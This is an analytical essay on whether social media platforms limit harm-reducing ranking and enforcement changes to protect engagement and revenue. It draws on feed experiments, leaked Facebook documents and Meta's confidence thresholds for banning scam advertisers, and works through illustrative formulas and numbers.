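If the standard deviation of sessions is as large as the average, a cautious guess for something that varies so much between people, detecting a 0.1% change takes 16 million people per group. An experiment with 360 per group could reliably detect only changes of about 21% or more. Adjusting for how much each person used the app beforehand lowers both numbers, but 360 people per group would still be too few to detect a 0.1% change. Only the platforms can test premise 2 with the precision they use for their own decisions.

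The published version of the experiment (*Science*, 2025) did find a loss of engagement. ScienceBlog reports that people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, although they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw. The Decoder also describes the reduction as slight. A slight loss is still consistent with premise 2.

The largest extension experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), complicates this picture. It randomly assigned 9,386 American desktop users to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings. Each ranking changed what people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time, between September 2024 and February 2025. Two rankings moved up "bridging" posts, which a classifier rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned, and one of them also moved down posts with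 insults, attacks on people's identity or moral outrage. The third, "challenging stereotypes", replaced political posts with ideologically surprising ones. The fourth, "diverse approval", replaced them with posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The fifth added news from reliable outlets.

Stray and colleagues report that the alternative rankings reduced use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. These are large relative to average desktop use, which was about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 3.0 on X and 1.8 on Reddit. Total time on the three platforms, estimated separately, fell by 0.19 minutes, which is only weak evidence of any change. The individual rankings had quite different effects:

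| Ranking | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging posts up, toxic posts down | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Bridging posts up | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Challenging stereotypes | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse approval | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Added news | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

The numbers are changes in daily active minutes compared with the control group. An asterisk marks a result that would occur less than 1% of the time if the ranking had no effect. The other results are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

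The individual rows are a better guide than the headline figures, which probably don't describe all five rankings. The headline figures match those Stray and colleagues give for the two bridging rankings alone, almost to the third decimal place. A simple average of the five rows would be about −0.29 on Facebook, +0.13 on X and −0.12 on Reddit. The likely reason for the difference is that the other three rankings started about a month later, which leaves the pooled statistical model with few matching control users for them.

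Only the first row includes a demotion of harmful posts, so it is the closest to a test of premise 2. It shows a 16% gain on X, a 12% loss on Reddit, and a 7% loss on Facebook, which is similar to the loss when the earlier extension hid toxic posts. The second row covers the same method without the demotion, so the difference between the two rows roughly estimates the effect of demoting toxic posts. By that estimate, demotion made very little difference on Facebook or Reddit and added about a third of a minute a day on X, so most of the Facebook loss came from promoting constructive posts.

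It is unclear why X was different. Stray and colleagues argue that we can't assume every platform has already found the best available trade-off between its business and society's interests. If X's ranking held attention less well than it could have, a change made for other reasons might improve both. People may also have moved from Facebook to X, since the extension altered both platforms. Toxic posts may also affect use differently in the short and long run. Piccardi and colleagues' participants used X somewhat less over a week with fewer hostile posts, while Stray and colleagues measured use over several months. But the two experiments changed different posts, so comparing them can't show that an early loss turned into a later gain.

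Across all five rankings, participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly because some rankings added news or challenged stereotypes. Challenging stereotypes still raised time on X by 12%. The ranking that demoted toxic posts did not significantly worsen reported experiences, and it was one of two that significantly reduced hostility between the parties.

The experiments support premise 2 for toxic posts on Facebook, where desktop time fell by several per cent in both tests. Sessions also fell in Facebook's own test of demoting "bad for the world" posts. The results for X conflict, so the premise can't be generalized to all harmful content. Any platform that relies on it would have to test it on its own users and for the kind of post in question.

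### Whether the losses last

A short launch test can be misleading about how quality terms affect engagement. Facebook ran a holdout in which some users' feeds were ranked with fewer of these terms. According to Cunningham and colleagues, these users were more active on most measures after a month, with about 0.4% more impressions, but less active than everyone else after two years. Most of the effect came from switching off two terms, which demoted clickbait and "ad farms" (sites that exist mainly to show ads).

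Facebook's quality terms increased engagement over two years, although they appeared to reduce it after one month. Within three months, YouTube recovered the watch time it had lost by demoting tabloid-style videos. When YouTube began to count watch time in 2012 instead of maximising clicks alone, clicks fell at first, but more people kept coming back in the long run.

The delay makes sense if clicks and habits respond at different speeds. When a platform demotes clickbait, the clicks disappear the same day. People need longer to notice that the feed wastes less of their time, and longer still to open the app more often as a result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a demotion immediately reduces use by 0.8% and that better habits eventually add 1.2%, building up gradually:

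change in use after t weeks = −0.8% + 1.2% × (1 − e^(−t/8))

After two weeks, use is down by 0.53%. It breaks even after about nine weeks, and after six months it is up by 0.35%. A two-week launch test with a guardrail of 0.1% would reject the change despite the later gain.

Companies know about this problem but can't easily solve it by running every test for longer. They test many changes, the feed itself changes in the meantime, and the slow effect on habits is hard to separate from noise. Cunningham and colleagues describe the same difficulty with the weights in the value function. There is no agreed best method for finding the weights that would keep the most users in the long run. Doing so by experiment takes many large, long tests, so platforms can try only a few combinations. Estimates from ordinary usage data are more precise but biased, because the people and visits being compared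 differ in ways the data don't record.

Short tests can also make a loss look too small. In 2018, Facebook gave some users a partly chronological feed. Their time on the site was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. In the 2020 experiments with a similar feed, time fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter kept one group on a chronological feed from 2016, and a 2022 paper found that this group saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. In these cases, people gradually lost the habit of using a feed that had become less interesting.

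An early loss may fade or grow, depending on why people visited. The recoveries at Facebook and YouTube both involved clickbait, ad farms and tabloid-style videos, which are low-quality posts in Cunningham's terms. Neither holdout isolates hate speech or other sensitive posts, which Cunningham expects to bring people back. The closest evidence on sensitive posts is the experiment by Stray and colleagues, who cite industry experience that people take about three months to adjust to a new ranking. The experiment's results should therefore mostly reflect settled habits. On Facebook, the ranking that demoted toxic posts still had a clear average loss over the period. The average doesn't show whether the loss was shrinking by the end, and the ranking also promoted other posts, but there is no sign of the full recovery that YouTube saw.

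### From lost time to lost revenue

In February 2018, a Facebook researcher switched off almost all ranking in the News Feed for 0.05% of users. *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 2021) reported on the leaked write-up, and Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* discusses the revenue findings. Engagement dropped significantly and people hid 50% more posts. They saw twice as many posts from public pages they didn't follow, which Facebook normally demoted heavily because of complaints. But they also scrolled further to find something interesting, saw more ads, and brought in more revenue.

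Facebook kept its ranking even though the test brought in more revenue without it, which is hard to square with the idea that the company simply does whatever earns the most. But as Techdirt points out, annoyed users might eventually have left, and users spent less time on the platform in the later chronological tests, which suggests that many would at least have visited less. A company that cares about revenue over several years would have good reason to turn down the extra money. The test shows that likes and comments can fall while revenue rises, at least for a while. It doesn't show that a platform can lose visitors or their time without losing revenue, and it didn't involve a harm classifier.

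A platform whose users spend less time on it could also try to compensate by showing more ads in the time that remains. *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) studied how people react to the number of ads, using an extension installed by 1,810 American Facebook users. Ads normally made up about 13% of the feed. For one group, the extension cut this share by 82% for six weeks. Time on Facebook rose by only 6%, and the effect on engagement remained small after nineteen weeks. The paper also cites a nine-year experiment on Facebook, which found that cutting the share of ads by 1% raises time spent by 0.094%.

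If people hardly notice more ads, replacing lost revenue looks easy. Suppose a safety change reduces time on Facebook by 1%. To show as many ads as before, the company would have to increase the share of ads in the feed by about 1.1%, from 13% to about 13.14%, or one additional ad in every 700 items. This allows for the small further loss of time that the extra ads cause. Even a 9.2% loss of time, as in the toxic-post experiment, would require raising the share only to about 14.5%.

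If Facebook could raise its profits by showing more ads, it could do so without the safety change and keep the additional revenue. It presumably stops at 13% because more ads wouldn't be more profitable, perhaps because advertisers would pay less for each one or people would start to ignore them. Once a company shows the most profitable number of ads, adding more doesn't raise its profits, and people spending less time on the platform lowers the maximum it can earn. Facebook could therefore protect its revenue by showing more ads only if it currently shows fewer than would be most profitable, for example because it is holding some back for future growth. So users' insensitivity to ads doesn't refute premise 3.

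The revenue a platform loses per minute of lost use also depends on which users cut back. In the ad study, about two-thirds of the daily variation in ad load came from lasting differences between users. Ads made up about 17.6% of the feed for a user one standard deviation above the average and 8.4% for a user one standard deviation below, so the first user saw about twice as many ads per item viewed. Kalra found that the heaviest viewers of toxic posts cut their use most. None of these experiments establishes whether those users are more or less valuable to advertisers than other people, though a platform could find out from its own records.

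Only one of the extension studies, the experiment that hid toxic posts, counted both harmful posts and ads. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues estimate that the two companies would have lost $440 across all participants over six weeks, at 2022 prices of $6.72 per thousand ads on Facebook and $1.74 on Twitter. That is less than two cents per person per day, but it corresponds to more than a quarter of the ads those people saw on Facebook's desktop site. With billions of users, even a much weaker filter could cost a great deal.

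The estimate assumes that the price of an ad stays the same, but it might rise for two reasons. If a platform cleaned up every feed, it would have fewer ads to sell, and advertisers would have to compete for them. An experiment on 742 people can't show this effect because it doesn't change the overall supply of ads. Advertisers might also pay more to appear in a cleaner feed. The average price would have to rise by 37% to make up fully for 27% fewer ads, and by about 6.4% to make up for the 6% drop on Twitter.

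Advertisers say they dislike harmful content, but there is little evidence on how much more they would pay to avoid it. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found no causal estimates, so they looked at what happened at Twitter after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022, when many advertisers expressed concern about appearing beside unsafe posts. The average price of a thousand ads fell about 61%, from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, then rose to $2.23 in 2024. These changes suggest that advertisers can punish a platform severely but may not do so for long. Both inferences are uncertain because much else changed at the company in those years, and the average price doesn't show how many ads it sold. Advertisers also can't react to harmful content they don't notice, and Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite a 2024 study by other researchers which found that advertisers were unaware of misinformation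 near their ads.

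## Facebook's ranking experiments and what it launched

Experiments on volunteers can show that people use a platform less when harmful posts disappear, but not how the platform's owner would respond. The best evidence on that comes from Facebook, whose parent company was renamed Meta in late 2021. Between 2018 and 2021, Facebook's staff tested several changes that made harmful or divisive posts less visible. Some of the results reached the press, partly through Frances Haugen, a former employee who gave internal documents to the US securities regulator.

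| Tool | Measured benefit | Measured cost | Decision | Recorded reason | Who recorded it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer viral videos, late 2017 | None published | About 5% of time spent | Launched | Better use of people's time, stronger business later | Zuckerberg, in public |
| No boost for predicted reshares, 2020 | Less false content | Not public | Launched for civic and health posts only, plus a few countries | No wider launch if interactions fell materially | A team leader, in a memo on Zuckerberg's views |
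| Less weight on angry reactions, 2019–2020 | Less misinformation and graphic violence | None found | Rejected in 2019, launched in 2020 | For the 2019 rejection, caution about ranking emotions | A staff member, in an internal document |
| Demotion of posts "bad for the world", 2020 | Fewer views of objectionable posts | Fewer sessions | Weaker version approved | The fall in sessions | The team, in an internal summary |
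| More weight on news quality, November 2020 | More views for mainstream news | Not public | Turned down in December | Always meant as temporary | Executives and a spokesman |
| No boost for predicted comments and shares on political posts, 2021 | Less political content | Not public | Launched, worldwide by 2022 | Drawbacks of engagement measures for sensitive topics | A vice president, to reporters |

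People inside Facebook recorded lost engagement as the reason for holding back on the "bad for the world" test and the proposal on predicted reshares. The reversal on news quality only suggests that motive. Staff gave a different reason for the delay over angry reactions. In the first and last rows of the table, Facebook gave up some engagement, or at least a way of getting it.

### Demoting posts that are "bad for the world"

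In 2020, Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. The poor ratings of very widely seen posts alarmed some employees. Engineers and data scientists then trained a model on the answers to predict which other posts users would call bad, and demoted those posts. They named the series of experiments "P(Bad for the World)", where P stands for probability.

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reported the results of two experiments from a summary on Facebook's internal network. The first reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but people also opened Facebook less often. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," the team wrote, explaining why it tried a different approach. The second experiment demoted a larger set of posts but demoted each one less strongly. A larger number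 of objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds than in the first test, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved this version.

Demoting many posts slightly might lose fewer sessions than demoting a few posts severely. Suppose the model flags a post with a predicted engagement score of 10 in both Ana's and Ben's feeds. The next-best post scores 9 in Ana's feed and 5 in Ben's. If the platform cuts the flagged post's score by 80%, to 2, both people see something else first, and the platform loses 6 points of predicted engagement in total. If it cuts the score by only 20%, to 8, the post loses first place only in Ana's feed, and the platform loses 1 point. A slight demotion moves a post out of first place only where the next-best post scores nearly as high. By applying it to more posts, the platform can make many more of these replacements, each with little loss of engagement.

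So the second version differed from the first in more than strength, and it may have prevented more harmful views for each session lost. But a mild demotion leaves a harmful post at the top of the feed when nothing else there is nearly as engaging, and the incentive argument is about such posts.

The team's summary is strong evidence that sessions influenced the decision, because the team wrote it for colleagues and had no obvious reason to invent the motive. It doesn't mention a manager rejecting the first version, so the team may have changed course because it expected a rejection. In that case, a guardrail would have worked without anyone enforcing it. The published account gives no figures for the fall in sessions or in exposure, so outsiders can't judge whether the trade-off was reasonable. It also doesn't show how long the fall in sessions would have lasted, though Facebook's two-year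 holdout showed that early losses can reverse.

The model's quality is also uncertain. A user might call an accurate report of a massacre "bad for the world" because the event was bad. If many did so, the stronger version would have demoted some important news, and Facebook would have had a reason to weaken that version besides its effect on sessions, which is the only reason given in the sentence quoted from the summary.

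Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, replied that the company never makes a News Feed change "solely" because of its effect on time spent, and that the people talking to the newspaper had no authority over decisions. The first statement is compatible with the summary, because sessions are a different measure from time spent and a reason can be decisive without being the only one. The second doesn't affect the summary, because the people who ran the test wrote it.

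### The 2018 change and the reshare proposals

In January 2018, Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) between friends and family over passive viewing, which he said research had linked to lower well-being. Hagey and Horwitz's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* reports another motive, based on internal memos and training videos. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook.

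Facebook measured the change's success with a point system. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30, with multipliers that depended on how the people involved knew each other. Before multipliers, a post with only 100 likes would earn 100 points, while one with 10 likes and five long, angry comments would earn 160.

Tests in August 2018 showed that people spent less time on Facebook, as the company had predicted. But the decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. Facebook had exchanged one kind of engagement for others it valued more. That summer, many users said in Facebook's surveys that their feeds had got worse.

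The new ranking also changed what people posted, an effect that launch tests mostly miss. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that a Polish political party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative because of the ranking. The party had an interest in blaming Facebook, but researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Spain, Taiwan and India.

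Facebook's data scientists traced much of the problem to reshares, which were unusually likely to contain misinformation and violent content. In April 2019, one of them proposed limiting "deep reshares", meaning posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original author. Staff later focused on a ranking term called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's rank if a model predicted that people would keep sharing and commenting on it as it passed down a chain of reshares. In early tests, weakening this term for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

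Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other content. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad," she wrote to colleagues in April 2020. She added that he was open to testing it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

This is the most direct statement of an engagement limit in any of the six cases. It comes from Stepanov's summary of a meeting, which gives a condition for launching but doesn't report that any test had failed it. The condition was hard to meet because MSI counted reshares and comments, so a change designed to stop rewarding them would probably lower MSI even if people were happier with the resulting feed. Since MSI isn't revenue, the memo supports premise 4, that managers decide by engagement or a similar goal, but it provides no evidence about premise 3.

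The restriction to civic and health posts also left gaps in some languages. An undated internal note, Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, explains that the company's civic classifier caught too little content in many countries at risk of violence. Staff therefore planned to remove downstream MSI for all content there and compare this with two other measures, slowing fast-moving reshares and demoting deep reshares. The test would run for a month on 4% of users (1% for each measure and 1% for a control group) in most of the highest-risk countries, excluding the US. Staff would judge the measures by their effect on inflammatory content and misinformation, but also on "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions".

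The authors preferred measures that ignore what a post is about because such measures don't need a good classifier. Poor classifiers were therefore a reason to adopt these measures, and Facebook couldn't have used them to justify rejecting the measures. The company used some of these measures abroad. According to a comment under the note, Facebook demoted deep reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and saw less inflammatory content as a result.

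During the 2020 US election, Facebook and outside academics ran a randomised test that removed all reshares from some people's feeds, a much stronger step than the one Stepanov proposed. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released*, these people saw 30.6% less content from untrustworthy sources. They also knew less about the news, and their political attitudes did not change significantly. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from New York University's research centre CSMaP, adds that clicks and reactions fell. This was a version of the trade-off that Zuckerberg worried about, though a milder change would presumably have had smaller effects on both untrustworthy content and engagement.

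Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will exploit any ranking formula to some extent and that the integrity team exists to limit the damage. In *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo to staff in autumn 2021, Facebook defended the 2018 change as the product of research on well-being but admitted that people had become more likely to see posts from relatives and old classmates with extreme views. Neither reply addresses the condition in Stepanov's memo.

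US senators later asked Meta how it resolves conflicts between engagement and safety metrics, and who decides. Meta (2023) replied in writing that it aims to build the best app over the long term and that safety is an important part of its assessment. It didn't say who decides. It also wrote that it wouldn't consider a team successful if the team's changes increased both engagement and problematic content. That statement doesn't cover changes that reduce both.

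### Angry reactions

Facebook delayed some staff proposals for reasons that had little to do with engagement. From 2017, its ranking counted each emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes. Merrill and Oremus (2021) found in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that the company lowered this to four in 2018. By 2019, its data scientists knew that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and toxic posts. Staff proposed counting several reactions as a single like or as nothing, but at the last minute the company dropped a plan to apply the idea worldwide. A staff member later wrote that "the voice of caution won out", because the company did not want to treat some emotions differently from others.

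Further research found that users disliked receiving angry reactions on their own posts. In 2020 Facebook cut the ranking weight of all reactions to one and a half likes, and that September it cut the weight of "angry" to zero. Data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. Premise 2 was false in this case, and Facebook could have had these benefits about a year earlier.

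Merrill and Oremus also describe a technical failure unrelated to motive. Facebook could halve the score of a post that its systems judged harmful, which normally pushed it far down the feed. But in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, while a few posts reached a billion and stayed at the top even after their scores were halved. A company can therefore choose to use a harm model and still see almost no effect on the most viral posts.

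### News quality after the 2020 election

Facebook gave news publishers a secret score for "news ecosystem quality", based on signals about their journalism. The score normally had little influence on ranking. In the days after the November 2020 presidential election, employees told Zuckerberg that false claims about the vote were spreading widely, and he agreed to increase the score's weight. Employees told Roose and colleagues that large mainstream outlets such as CNN and NPR then became much more visible, and hyperpartisan pages on the right and the left became less so.

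An independent study of 1.3 million American desktop users found a smaller benefit. Daily visits to low-quality publishers fell, but their traffic from month to month hardly changed, according to a summary of the study by Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*. Website visits don't capture what people read inside Facebook, so this doesn't contradict the employees' account.

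Some employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay, but Facebook turned the weight back down in December. Guy Rosen, who ran the integrity division, said Facebook had never planned to make such changes permanent, and a spokesman repeated this in Deccan Herald's *Facebook reverses postelection algorithm changes that boosted news from authoritative sources*.

No one recorded lost engagement as the reason for ending the change, and Roose and colleagues wrote that even the employees who wanted to keep it were unsure how it affected time spent. The suspicion that engagement was the reason is based on how the company handled other proposals. The autumn 2021 memo gives a different explanation for ending the emergency measures as a group, saying they were blunt instruments that also restricted a lot of harmless material. Its example is a limit on live videos that might be about the election,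 which also affected some unrelated videos. That explanation fits this case less well, because giving more weight to an existing publisher score is a much less blunt measure. A private company might still hesitate, for political or principled reasons, to rank publishers by quality permanently.

Meta told the senators that the measure was still available for temporary use. Meanwhile, it kept or added other signals. From January 2021, it reduced the distribution of articles without original reporting or analysis, according to a company announcement with later updates, *Prioritizing Original News Reporting on Facebook* (Brown and Levin, 2020). In December 2021, the company stopped using another signal, whether a publisher named its authors, because that signal had no significant effect.

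### Fewer viral videos

Facebook (2018) announced with its annual results in January 2018 that it had begun to show fewer viral videos, and that its changes had reduced time on Facebook by "roughly 50 million hours every day". In Facebook's *META Q4 2017 Earnings Call*, Zuckerberg put the loss at about 5%. The two figures are consistent, since together they imply a billion hours a day, or about 43 minutes for each of Facebook's 1.4 billion daily users. In its later answers to the senators, Meta wrongly attributed the 50 million hours to the ranking change announced in January 2018. The original announcement attributes them to changes made in the previous quarter.

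Facebook also lost 700,000 daily users in the US and Canada, its first decline there, and its finance chief said that the changes had contributed to the fall, according to Reuters' *Facebook forecasts rising ad sales despite dip in usage*. Advertising revenue for the quarter was still 48% higher than a year before, mostly because the average price of an ad had risen by 43%. That comparison doesn't show what revenue would have been without the changes.

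Zuckerberg also gave investors a commercial reason for the changes. He said people tend to skip the ad when they come across a viral video, but will put up with ads to see something they care about. Facebook was therefore giving up time it considered less valuable in the hope of a stronger business later. The case shows that Facebook can accept a large fall in use. It is weaker evidence that the company would accept one to reduce harm, because the changes targeted passive viewing and the company published no measure of harm. The later disputes were also about sessions and MSI, which Facebook valued more than time spent.

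### Political posts since 2021

The 2021 decision on political posts is a better counterexample, since it removed part of the engagement reward that staff had criticised. Facebook began testing ways to show less politics in February 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol and complaints from users. In August it said it was putting less emphasis on predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts, and more on predicted negative feedback (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021, *Political Content in Feeds*). Cunningham and colleagues quote a stronger internal description, which said the company would remove "all weight" that these two predictions had added to the rank of civic posts. Backstrom said that for sensitive topics the drawbacks of engagement-based measures outweighed the benefits.

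Facebook applied the change worldwide in July 2022. In surveys during the tests, users said they saw less of the content they didn't find valuable. Social Media Today, citing internal documents obtained by the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that political content fell from 6% of views around the 2020 election to less than 3%. Meta didn't disclose in its announcements how much engagement it lost.

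The decision doesn't show that Zuckerberg had dropped his April 2020 condition. That condition applied to all content, most of which is not political, whereas the new rule covered content that made up a small share of views and that many users had asked to see less often. The company had also pushed a harsher demotion of all content on sensitive topics before it settled on this gentler approach in the summer of 2022. Internal analysts judged that heavy demotions would come at a "high and inefficient cost", The Washington Times (2023) reported. They probably had more than lost engagement in mind. Views of high-quality news publishers fell more than views of outlets that users trusted less, and complaints about misinformation increased.

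Talaga and colleagues measured the longer-run effect from outside the company, using 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations. Reactions to these posts fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to posts by sports leagues, shops and other non-news pages rose. Low-quality outlets lost the most, which seems to conflict with the internal finding about trusted publishers. But the two comparisons cover different periods and outlets, and reactions are a proxy for views.

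In January 2025, Meta ended its policy of showing less political content by default and returned to a more personalised approach. Reactions to news then rose again, especially for low-quality outlets, though Talaga and colleagues' data end only five weeks after the change.

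## How certain a model must be before a platform acts

Facebook's ranking disputes were mostly about how far to demote a post. For removals and bans, the equivalent setting is the confidence threshold. A company that sets it close to certainty can run an accurate classifier on everything and still leave most of its predictions unused.

Suppose a platform scores 100,000 advertisers for fraud, with these invented results:

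| Predicted probability of fraud | Advertisers | Fraudsters among them | Honest advertisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 1,000 | 970 | 30 |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 4,000 | 3,520 | 480 |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 6,000 | 3,900 | 2,100 |
| Below 0.50 | 89,000 | 1,780 | 87,220 |

If the platform bans everyone the model scores at 0.95 or above, it stops fewer than 10% of the 10,170 fraudsters and bans 30 honest businesses. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 would stop 44% of the fraudsters but ban 510 honest businesses, and lowering it to 0.50 would stop 82% but ban 2,610. The best threshold depends on how bad it is to miss a fraudster compared with banning an honest business.

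### The costs behind a threshold

Let C_FP be the cost a company puts on a false positive, such as banning an honest advertiser, and C_FN the cost it puts on a false negative, such as leaving a fraudster in business. If an item has a probability p of being harmful, acting on it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and leaving it alone is a mistake with probability p. Acting has the lower expected cost when

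p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

A company that considers the two mistakes equally bad should therefore act when the model is more than 50% certain of a violation. Conversely, a threshold of t implies that the company treats a false positive as t ÷ (1 − t) times as bad as a false negative.

| Threshold | Implied cost of a false positive, relative to a false negative |
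|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 94% | 15.7 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

By this reasoning, a company that bans advertisers only when it is at least 95% certain they are fraudsters considers one wrongful ban as bad as 19 missed fraudsters. The ratio climbs steeply near certainty, so raising the threshold from 95% to 99% changes the company's priorities much more than raising it from 50% to 54%.

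The calculation assumes that the scores are calibrated, meaning that 95% of the items with a score of 0.95 are harmful. Many classifiers don't meet this condition without adjustment. Suppose engineers train one on a set of posts of which half break a rule, then use it on a platform where only one post in 10,000 does. In the training set, 99% of the posts that scored 0.99 broke the rule. On the platform, harmless posts are about 10,000 times as common as harmful ones, so only about 1% of the posts with that score break the rule. Engineers can correct for this by checking samples of high-scoring posts. Without that correction, we can infer little from a platform's threshold about how bad the platform considers each kind of mistake.

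The calculation also assumes that the company can only act or do nothing. In practice it can often ask a person to check. Suppose a reviewer is always right, c is the cost of a review, and D is the harm that a bad item does while it waits. Automatic removal is then better than review when

p > (C_FP − c) ÷ (C_FP + D)

A company might count either kind of mistake as 10 units of harm and a review as 0.1. If reviewers work quickly and a bad item does only 0.4 units of harm while it waits, the company should remove items automatically only when the model is more than 95% certain, even though it considers the two mistakes equally bad. If the queue is so long that half the harm is done before review (D = 5), the threshold should fall to 66%. A very high threshold for automatic removal is therefore reasonable for a company with enough reviewers, and much harder to justify for one with too few.

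### Meta's threshold for scam advertisers

Meta bans an advertiser for fraud only if its automated systems calculate at least a 95% chance that the advertiser is committing it, according to internal documents obtained by Reuters for a 2025 series, collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Much of the fraud came from advertisers the systems had already flagged as suspicious. In late 2024, staff estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads (those with clear signs of fraud) a day, and that Meta earned about $7 billion a year from them. Meta also projected that all ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, or about $16 billion.

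Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the 10.1% figure "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but he declined to give a corrected one. Meta also said fraud accounts for less than 10% of its revenue, according to Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*. These replies concern the broad projection, not the $7 billion estimate for the riskiest ads.

The trade-off here is with advertising revenue, not engagement. The scam documents are therefore evidence about whether Meta limits its use of a model to protect its income, but they can't support premise 2, that using a model lowers engagement. Concern for engagement sometimes favoured enforcement. In 2022, Meta told staff to concentrate on scammers posing as celebrities and major brands, partly because such scams threatened to reduce user engagement.

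Lost revenue changes the formula for the threshold. The company loses an advertiser's payments, R, whether the ban is right or wrong, so it does better by banning only when

p > (C_FP + R) ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose a wrongful ban does 40 units of harm and missing a fraudster does 60. If revenue doesn't count, the threshold for a ban is 40%. If the company also counts 55 units of lost revenue for each ban, the threshold rises to 95%, and if the lost revenue exceeds 60, the company never bans the advertiser. Reuters' reporting doesn't show that Meta derived its threshold this way. A 95% threshold could come either from great concern for honest advertisers or from moderate concern for them plus a desire to keep the revenue.

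Meta's handling of repeat offenders is a better clue. A small advertiser had to be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes. False alarms may explain part of this gap, because an advertiser with a million ads will attract more of them than one with 20. For the larger advertiser, 500 strikes is one for every 2,000 ads. But a company worried only about false alarms could set the limit as a share of an advertiser's ads. Meta's name for the accounts suggests that it also considered how much they spent.

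A threshold also does nothing about ads that the rules don't cover. Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at the country's users, and Meta's staff concluded that only 23% broke its policies. The rest, which included offers of fake concert tickets, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". A classifier trained to enforce the written policy could be perfectly accurate and still not flag these ads.

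### The revenue guardrail and penalty bids

In the first half of 2025, Meta told the team that vetted questionable advertisers not to take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion, according to a document from that February. The limit covered revenue from both scam ads and legitimate ads blocked by mistake. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails." Stone replied that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. The manager was still telling staff to plan around it, though executives may well have been willing to exceed it.

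The $135 million is about a week's revenue from the "higher risk" scam ads. If the team had spent the whole allowance on those ads and made no mistakes, it could have blocked just under 4% of six months' worth. This assumes that Meta counted the full price of each blocked ad as lost. But when Meta blocks an ad, it can sell the space to the next-highest bidder. If that bidder pays 90% as much, Meta loses only a tenth of the scammer's payment, and $135 million would cover blocking about $1.35 billion of scam ads.

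Meta also planned much larger reductions, and resale may explain how it could. It aimed to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027. A fall of 2.8 percentage points in one year is nearly 19 times the 0.15% guardrail, but with resale it wouldn't have to cost Meta 2.8% of its revenue. The documents describe Meta planning to reduce scams at a pace set partly by the cost, and weighing its scam revenue against the fines it expected.

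For advertisers below the 95% threshold, Meta adopted "penalty bids", which make suspected scammers pay more to win the auctions for ad space. Suppose Meta counts such an advertiser's bid at 70% of its value, and the winner pays just enough to beat the next bidder. A suspected scammer bids $10:

| Rival's bid | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $6 | Scammer wins, pays $6 | Scammer wins, pays $8.57 |
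| $8 | Scammer wins, pays $8 | Rival wins, pays $7 |

In this simplified auction, Meta earns more when the scammer still wins and less when the scammer loses, so critics could reasonably suspect that it was charging extra for fraud. But Stone said tests in the months after the policy began showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower overall ad revenue. If so, penalty bids resemble Facebook's mild demotion of posts that were "bad for the world", since both reduce harm while giving up little of what the company values.

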